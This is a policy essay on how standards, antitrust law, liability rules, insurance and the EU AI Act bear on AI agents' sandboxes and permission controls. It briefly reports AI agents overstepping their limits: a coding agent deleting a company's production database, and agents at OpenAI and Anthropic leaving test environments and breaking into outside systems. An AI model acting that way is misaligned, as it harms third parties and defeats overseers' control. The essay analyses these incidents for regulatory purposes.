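In the TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that NIST's guidance leaves victims exposed. Under the guidance, organisations should coordinate with affected parties and give outsiders a way to report incidents. But because it is voluntary, a business harmed by somebody else's agent still depends on the operator's willingness to cooperate.

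### Did the standards keep up with the products?

| Date | NIST publication | Status | Product release around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Request for information | Questions for comment | OpenClaw's sandbox, off by default (8 January) |
| 5 February 2026 | Concept paper on agent identity | Draft | Copilot CLI's Autopilot for all users (17 February) |
| 27 August 2026 | *Back to the Future* | Blog post | Auto mode as Claude Code's default on many plans (14 August) |
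| October 2026 | Guidance on rogue agents | Version 1.0, voluntary | Auto mode announced for other Claude apps (22 October) |
| 27 October 2026 | Design tenets | Blog post | Approval before downloads in Antigravity's browser agent (9 November) |

The concept paper came out 415 days after Cursor first let its agent run commands without asking. NIST's only completed guidance on the list mainly addresses AI developers' own training and testing. Industry groups have been a little faster. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) reached version 1.0 on 20 March, six weeks after NIST's draft. Like NIST's guidance, it is voluntary.

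The one advantage of slow standard-setting is that it leaves time for new controls to appear. A NIST standard finished in early 2026, before Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor released their classifiers, might have required human approval. To reduce the delay without guessing which control will work best, NIST could first standardise how companies describe their controls, such as what a "sandbox" must cover and whether it is on by default.

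Many organisations besides NIST are doing this work. In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) finds less duplication among them than one might expect. One group at the IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, is working on a way for automated visitors to prove their identity to websites. A common method would make it easier for other companies to sign their agents' requests, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT agent, but it wouldn't stop shops from blocking those agents.

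### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

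It isn't clear whether any of this will affect product permissions. "Internal controls" usually means a company's own procedures, such as who must approve a risky decision, rather than the settings in its products. A company could meet such a standard and still leave its coding agent's sandbox off by default. But the January standards could go further, for instance by requiring an internal safety team to approve new autonomy features before release.

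Outside auditors may matter sooner, since most products in the 2025 AI Agent Index had no public information about outside safety testing. An auditor with access to a company's records could check whether a permission system works as described, and perhaps whether a control was nearly ready when the company chose to launch without it. Customers would benefit directly only if the companies published the findings.

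The accord covers much of the market but not all of it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI make seven of the twelve products compared earlier. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and Perplexity aren't among the six companies, and OpenClaw is an open-source project. If the minimum standards slowed releases, companies outside the accord could gain customers by ignoring them.

### Could an agreement on controls break antitrust law?

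Antitrust law limits what rival companies can agree to do together. According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

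An agreement on permission controls would probably carry less antitrust risk than an agreement to slow down, though how much less depends on its terms. American courts are very hostile to agreements between rivals to fix prices or restrict output, but they usually judge technical standards by their overall effect on competition, because standards can help buyers and make products work together.

A safety purpose isn't a complete defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because price competition would lead to unsafe work. Companies can also be liable for how they influence a standard. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), steel producers had packed a meeting of a fire safety association with new members to keep a rival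 plastic product out of its electrical code. The court let a verdict against one of them stand.

A common test for classifiers, with published results, would probably be fairly safe, since it gives buyers more information and leaves each company free to release what it likes. MCP is similar because it helps products work together. A promise that no company will release an automatic mode before a certain date would be much riskier, because it resembles the slowdown agreement that the subscribers allege. A minimum control, such as a sandbox on by default, falls in between. It would be easier to defend if small companies could take part in setting the standard and the standard allowed more than one design.

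In the two-firm game, a shared minimum helps because it stops either firm from gaining customers by shipping early, but that same restriction could attract a lawsuit. A standard that leaves each company more freedom over its release dates carries less legal risk but has less effect on the race. If the law set the minimum, rivals would not need to make an agreement.

Clearer guidance from regulators could still help companies agree on voluntary standards. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance. If regulators confirmed that companies may agree on tests and minimum controls, though not on launch dates, companies would have less reason to cite antitrust law as an obstacle to a common standard.

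## Liability and regulation

Unlike a voluntary standard, a court judgment is binding. In the two-firm game, both firms wait for the sandbox once each bears more than three-quarters of the harm it causes. Liability law is one way to raise that share, and its effect depends on what counts as carelessness, who can sue, and what the customer agreed to.

### When a missing sandbox is negligent

American courts sometimes explain negligence with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbour and sank while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner should take a precaution when its burden (*B*) is less than the probability of an accident (*P*) times the loss (*L*):

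*B < P × L*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coding agent has no default sandbox:

- **B:** A default sandbox would cost $2 per user a month, including the tasks it disrupts.
- **P:** Each month, 1 user in 10,000 has a serious accident.
- **L:** Each accident costs $50,000.

The expected loss is $50,000 divided by 10,000, or $5 per user per month. The sandbox costs less than that, so leaving it out is negligent if it would have prevented the accidents.

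A real sandbox prevents only some losses, and this one must prevent at least 40% of them to justify its cost of $2 per user. Zhong and colleagues found that 42% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks they studied did harm outside the project folder. If losses follow the same pattern, a sandbox that protects everything outside the project saves about $2.10 per user, barely more than it costs. An undo feature that also covers the project might be better value.

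The formula includes everyone's losses, but a company choosing a release date may consider only the losses it expects to pay for. If it pays for a quarter of the harm, leaving out the sandbox costs it $1.25 per user a month, which is less than it saves.

Courts also rarely know *P*, so a judge might look at what other companies do. Codex's Mac sandbox shows that a default sandbox was feasible in April 2025. But a company can't defend itself simply by showing that most of its rivals had no sandbox. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tugs carried radios then, but Hand still held the owners responsible, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

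### Who should pay when the user turned the control off?

A user who turns on bypass mode after a clear warning has accepted some of the risk. The user also knows better than the company whether the computer holds anything valuable and is backed up. If the company had to pay for every accident in bypass mode, it would probably remove the mode or raise prices, so that careful users would help pay for careless users' mistakes.

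A company should bear more responsibility if it made the control hard to keep on, as Cursor did for users whose ordinary tasks failed in the sandbox. If a company can see from its own data that a quarter of sessions start in bypass mode, it would have difficulty arguing that this use was unexpected.

Many courts can divide the loss between the user and the company. If a court finds the user 70% responsible for a $50,000 accident, the company pays $15,000. The company has already built the sandbox in such a case, so the question is whether it should have kept a smaller control in place. Hermes, for example, blocks a few catastrophic commands even in bypass mode. If a block like that costs 10 cents per user a month and prevents a tenth of the $5 expected loss, it saves 50 cents. The company's 30% share is 15 cents, which is more than the block costs, so even partial liability gives it a reason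 to keep the block.

Splitting the loss makes less sense when the agent harms someone other than the user. A person whose confidential email reaches a stranger never agreed to bypass mode, so the user's consent shouldn't reduce that person's compensation. The company and the user can settle afterwards who reimburses whom.

### What the terms of service leave

Contracts often determine who pays before a court considers negligence. In versions in force during 2025, OpenAI's terms for individuals capped its liability at the greater of $100 and what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's consumer terms used the same formula but counted only six months of payments. OpenAI's terms also made users responsible for checking the output, including by human review where appropriate.

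Under the 12-month limit, a customer who pays $20 a month can recover at most $240 of a $50,000 loss, or about 0.5%. In the sandbox example, the company's expected liability falls from $5 per user a month to 2.4 cents:

*$240 / 10,000 = $0.024*

With that limit, the threat of customer lawsuits gives the company almost no reason to spend $2 on a sandbox, though lost customers and bad publicity may still give it one. The limit doesn't bind people who never accepted the terms, and courts often refuse to enforce such limits after gross negligence or deliberate harm. Large business customers can sometimes negotiate a higher limit.

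### The EU's new product liability rules

European consumers are gaining rights that these terms can't remove. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. It makes manufacturers pay for certain damage caused by a defective product even if they weren't careless, and no contract can limit what they owe the injured person.

The original text of Directive (EU) 2024/2853 covered products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. In May, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to "after 8 December", so the directive also covers products placed on the market on the 9th.

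The 1985 rules still apply to products already on the market, which probably include most of the agents compared earlier. But a company that adds autonomy through updates could bring an older product under the stricter rules, because a large enough update makes it a new product. Unless other safety rules set a different threshold, the update must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the company didn't foresee in its first risk assessment, and must also change or increase the danger. Letting a coding agent operate every application on the computer might qualify, but a bug fix wouldn't.

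EU countries also have to write the directive into national law, and many are late. In August 2026, three countries had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve had draft laws, seven were at an early stage, and five had made no known public progress, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany's Bundestag passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) notes that Austria's government still hadn't sent a bill to parliament on 4 December, five days before the deadline.

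In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely directly on the directive against a company. Courts there must interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as they can, and the person may have a claim against the state.

### What makes an agent defective?

The directive treats software as a product whether it runs on the user's computer or in the cloud, and whether or not the user pays. It treats an AI developer as a manufacturer. It exempts free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This exemption may well cover OpenClaw, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for the software's defects.

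A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Several of the details matter for agents:

- **Warnings aren't enough.** A manufacturer can't make an unsafe product safe by listing its dangers. Courts must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as mistakes people make when they lose concentration. Approval fatigue seems to fit that description.
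- **Unexpected behaviour is no excuse.** A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour stays liable for the harm that behaviour causes.
- **Weak security can be a defect.** An attacker's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. If a prompt injection succeeds because the agent is less secure than people can reasonably expect, the company can't pass the blame to whoever wrote the injection.
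- **Missing updates can be a defect too.** A company that still controls its software can't escape liability by arguing that the product was safe at launch and became unsafe only because a necessary update never came. But a user who negligently fails to install an available update may receive less compensation.

A product isn't defective just because a rival's is better or because its maker later improves it. Codex's default sandbox therefore wouldn't be enough to prove that Claude Code was defective without one, and neither would the fact that Anthropic later added one. The rule on later improvements is sensible because companies might otherwise avoid adding controls for fear of admitting a fault.

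A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence looks weak for prompt injection and accidental deletion, which were well known by 2026. Finland doesn't allow the defence at all, according to Reed Smith.

### Proving it

The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. That would often be impossible with an AI agent if the company held all the evidence, so the European Parliament and Council made it easier in three steps:

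1. **The claimant shows that the claim is plausible.** The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence.
2. **If the company doesn't disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.** It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
3. **If the case is still too technical to prove, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.** The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI works.

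The company can challenge each of these presumptions. Disclosure may matter most for the argument about competition, because it could produce the planning documents that outsiders now lack.

Businesses object that the third step is vague. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the European Commission for guidance on the presumptions. The concern is reasonable because Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make the third step easier to reach than the directive's drafters intended.

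### A company's database and a family's photographs

The directive compensates only individuals, and only for some kinds of loss. PocketOS couldn't claim for the database that a coding agent deleted, because it is a company and used the data for business. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) also records a 30-hour outage. A car rental customer who lost money because of the outage probably couldn't claim either, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss.

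If an agent asked to tidy a laptop deletes a family's photographs, the owner has a good claim, because the owner is a person, the data are private, and most people would expect a tidying agent not to delete them. The claim may not be large, however. If a repair shop can recover the pictures for €800, the company owes €800. If a free backup exists, there may be no loss to compensate. If the pictures are permanently lost, the owner can be compensated for their sentimental value only where national law allows it.

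| Loss caused by a defective agent | Likely result under the directive |
|---|---|
| A company's database | No claim |
| Family photographs, no backup | Recovery costs, and perhaps more under national law |
| Family photographs, free backup | Usually nothing to compensate |
| A freelance photographer's client pictures | No claim, because the data are professional |
| Photographs used both privately and for work | No claim for the data |
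| An unwanted purchase | No claim, because the loss is purely financial |
| A private email sent to a stranger | No claim for the leak itself, though data protection law may help |

The directive therefore covers the worst agent accidents poorly. Expensive accidents mostly happen to companies, which have to rely on contracts and ordinary national law. Consumers have stronger rights, but their losses are often small. The directive also does little about unwanted purchases and leaked messages, two of the main risks of browser and personal agents.

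Small claims can still add up, because the new rules drop the €500 threshold for property damage and countries can let groups sue together. If an agent with 10 million users deleted photographs for 1 in 10,000 of them, and each recovery cost €800, the company would face claims of €800,000. That might pay for some engineering, but it is little for a company of that size. The directive will probably increase the number of claims, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy.

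### California's AB 316 and the federal bills

The United States has no equivalent federal law, so most claims depend on state law and contracts. Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, someone who developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The law probably changes few outcomes, because courts were already unlikely to accept this argument. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about a refund, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay.

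AB 316 removes only the defense that an AI agent acted on its own. A claimant must still prove the case, and the defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, couldn't have foreseen it, or shares the blame with somebody else. Amazon could still argue, as it did about the Kiro outage, that an employee had misconfigured the permissions, because that defense attributes the harm to a person. The law also applies to businesses that use agents. If a PocketOS customer sued PocketOS in California, the company couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent had acted on its own.

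American courts also often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, on the grounds that the parties should have dealt with them in a contract. A business that loses a database may therefore be unable to recover more than the liability limit in the terms of service.

Two Senate bills from 2025 take opposite approaches to developer liability. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products, let people sue developers over defective designs, and restrict contract terms that limit developers' liability. The RISE Act, from Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers publish information about how the systems work. The AI LEAD Act would do more to close the gap between autonomy and permission controls, because the contract terms it restricts reduce what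 developers pay when their systems cause harm. Either bill would have to be reintroduced if it is not enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

Lawsuits so far offer little guidance on liability for missing permission controls. Amazon's case against Perplexity is about access to a website, not damage to a customer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) lists a Hugging Face lawsuit among incidents involving OpenAI's agents. But that breach came from a test inside OpenAI, so a ruling might not settle what a company owes customers who use its default settings.

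### What insurers cover

Insurance could replace the rare, large cost of an accident with a regular premium that depends on a product's controls. Suppose a sandbox prevents 60% of the losses in the earlier example. An insurer that covers the whole $5 expected loss could charge $3 less per month for a product with the sandbox. The sandbox costs $2, so the company would save $1 per user.

Insurers have been cautious. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced generative AI exclusions that an insurer can add to a company's general liability policy. Even without an exclusion, the standard policy doesn't count electronic data as tangible property, so it probably wouldn't pay for a deleted database. Cyber insurance may cover lost data, but some policies require an attack or unauthorised access, and an agent that uses a valid password may not meet that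 condition.

Some specialists sell cover for AI failures. In 2025, Armilla began offering it through the Lloyd's insurance market for cases where an AI system performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. This cover suits a model that deteriorates better than an agent that was unsafe from the start, although an insurer could refuse to cover such an agent or charge more for it.

Existing insurance policies may not cover every liability under the new European rules. A German trade notice, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), urges insurance brokers to check their business clients' coverage, and Reed Smith advises companies to review whether their policies cover software defects and lost data.

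Insurers can set a sensible discount for using a sandbox only if they know how many accidents it prevents. Standard definitions and shared accident reports would help insurers as much as buyers.

### Does the AI Act reach product permissions?

The EU's AI Act relies on fines rather than compensation. Its first major enforcement cases may involve AI agents, though not agents working for customers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or be delayed until January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission confirmed only that it had asked both companies for information and was assessing their replies.

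In the summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments. OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude broke into those of three organisations. The Commission asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The Act exempts research and testing before a product's release, so lawyers dispute whether it applies to the incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act gives this view some support, since it requires developers of the most capable models to address serious risks from developing a model as well as from selling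 it.

Even if the Commission wins, the cases may not affect permission prompts or sandboxes, because these duties apply to the companies that develop the models. A company that only builds an agent on somebody else's model may have none, although it chooses the agent's default settings.

For products, the Act's most relevant rules are those for high-risk systems, such as ones that screen job applicants. These systems will need effective human oversight, including a way to stop them, and must be designed to help overseers notice when they are relying on the system too readily. These requirements address approval fatigue quite directly, but ordinary coding and shopping agents usually won't count as high-risk.

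The EU's lesser-known Cyber Resilience Act (2024) comes closer to regulating defaults. From December 2027, it is due to require software and connected devices to have a secure configuration by default. It doesn't mention agent sandboxes, so regulators or courts would have to decide whether an agent that runs commands without a sandbox or approval meets that requirement. If the agent doesn't, the Product Liability Directive would make a claimant's case easier, because a product that breaks a relevant safety rule is presumed defective.

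### Objections to relying on liability

One objection to liability is that it delays useful products. Suppose the agent in the earlier example is worth $30 a month to each user, and the sandbox will take six months to build. Waiting avoids $30 in expected losses per user but costs each user $180 in benefits. Releasing the agent immediately is better for society, even if the company has to pay for every accident.

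That is a good argument against banning releases without a sandbox. But under liability, a company that expects to earn enough from the agent can still launch it and pay for the accidents. It can also release the agent first on the operating systems where the sandbox already works, or to a small group, as Anthropic did with its Chrome extension. The objection is stronger if courts award damages far greater than the harm caused, or if the rules are so unclear that companies withhold safe products.

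Januschewsky, who builds software with Claude Code and plans to start testing an email app with other users in December, argues that the new directive matters more than the AI Act for small firms that make their own software. A sandbox that costs $200,000 to develop would cost 20 cents per user for a company with a million users, but $400 per user for a company with 500. A large company can also survive a lawsuit that would bankrupt a small one.

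The directive gives small software makers only limited relief. A company that builds their software into its own product can agree not to recover its compensation costs from them, but they remain liable to the injured person. This is hard on small firms, but a family that loses its photographs suffers the same loss whatever the company's size. Small firms can reduce the cost by using sandboxes that others have built, as Codex did on the Mac.

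The third objection is that liability comes too late. The EU adopted the directive 777 days before it begins to apply, and in that time Cursor, Claude Code and Copilot CLI all released bypass modes and then sandboxes. A lawsuit can take years more, and the product may have changed completely by then.

Liability can affect a release date even before anybody sues, if the company expects to pay for accidents. A company that knows a court may later read its launch documents also has a reason to be careful. These effects depend on fairly predictable rules, though, and courts have not yet interpreted the directive in cases about agents.

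The threat of liability also does little to deter a company that couldn't pay the damages. A start-up with $2 million has little more reason to prevent a $50 million accident than a $2 million one, because either would bankrupt it. Governments could require such companies to carry insurance, as many do for drivers. But if insurers won't cover agents at a price start-ups can afford, the requirement would leave the market to larger companies.
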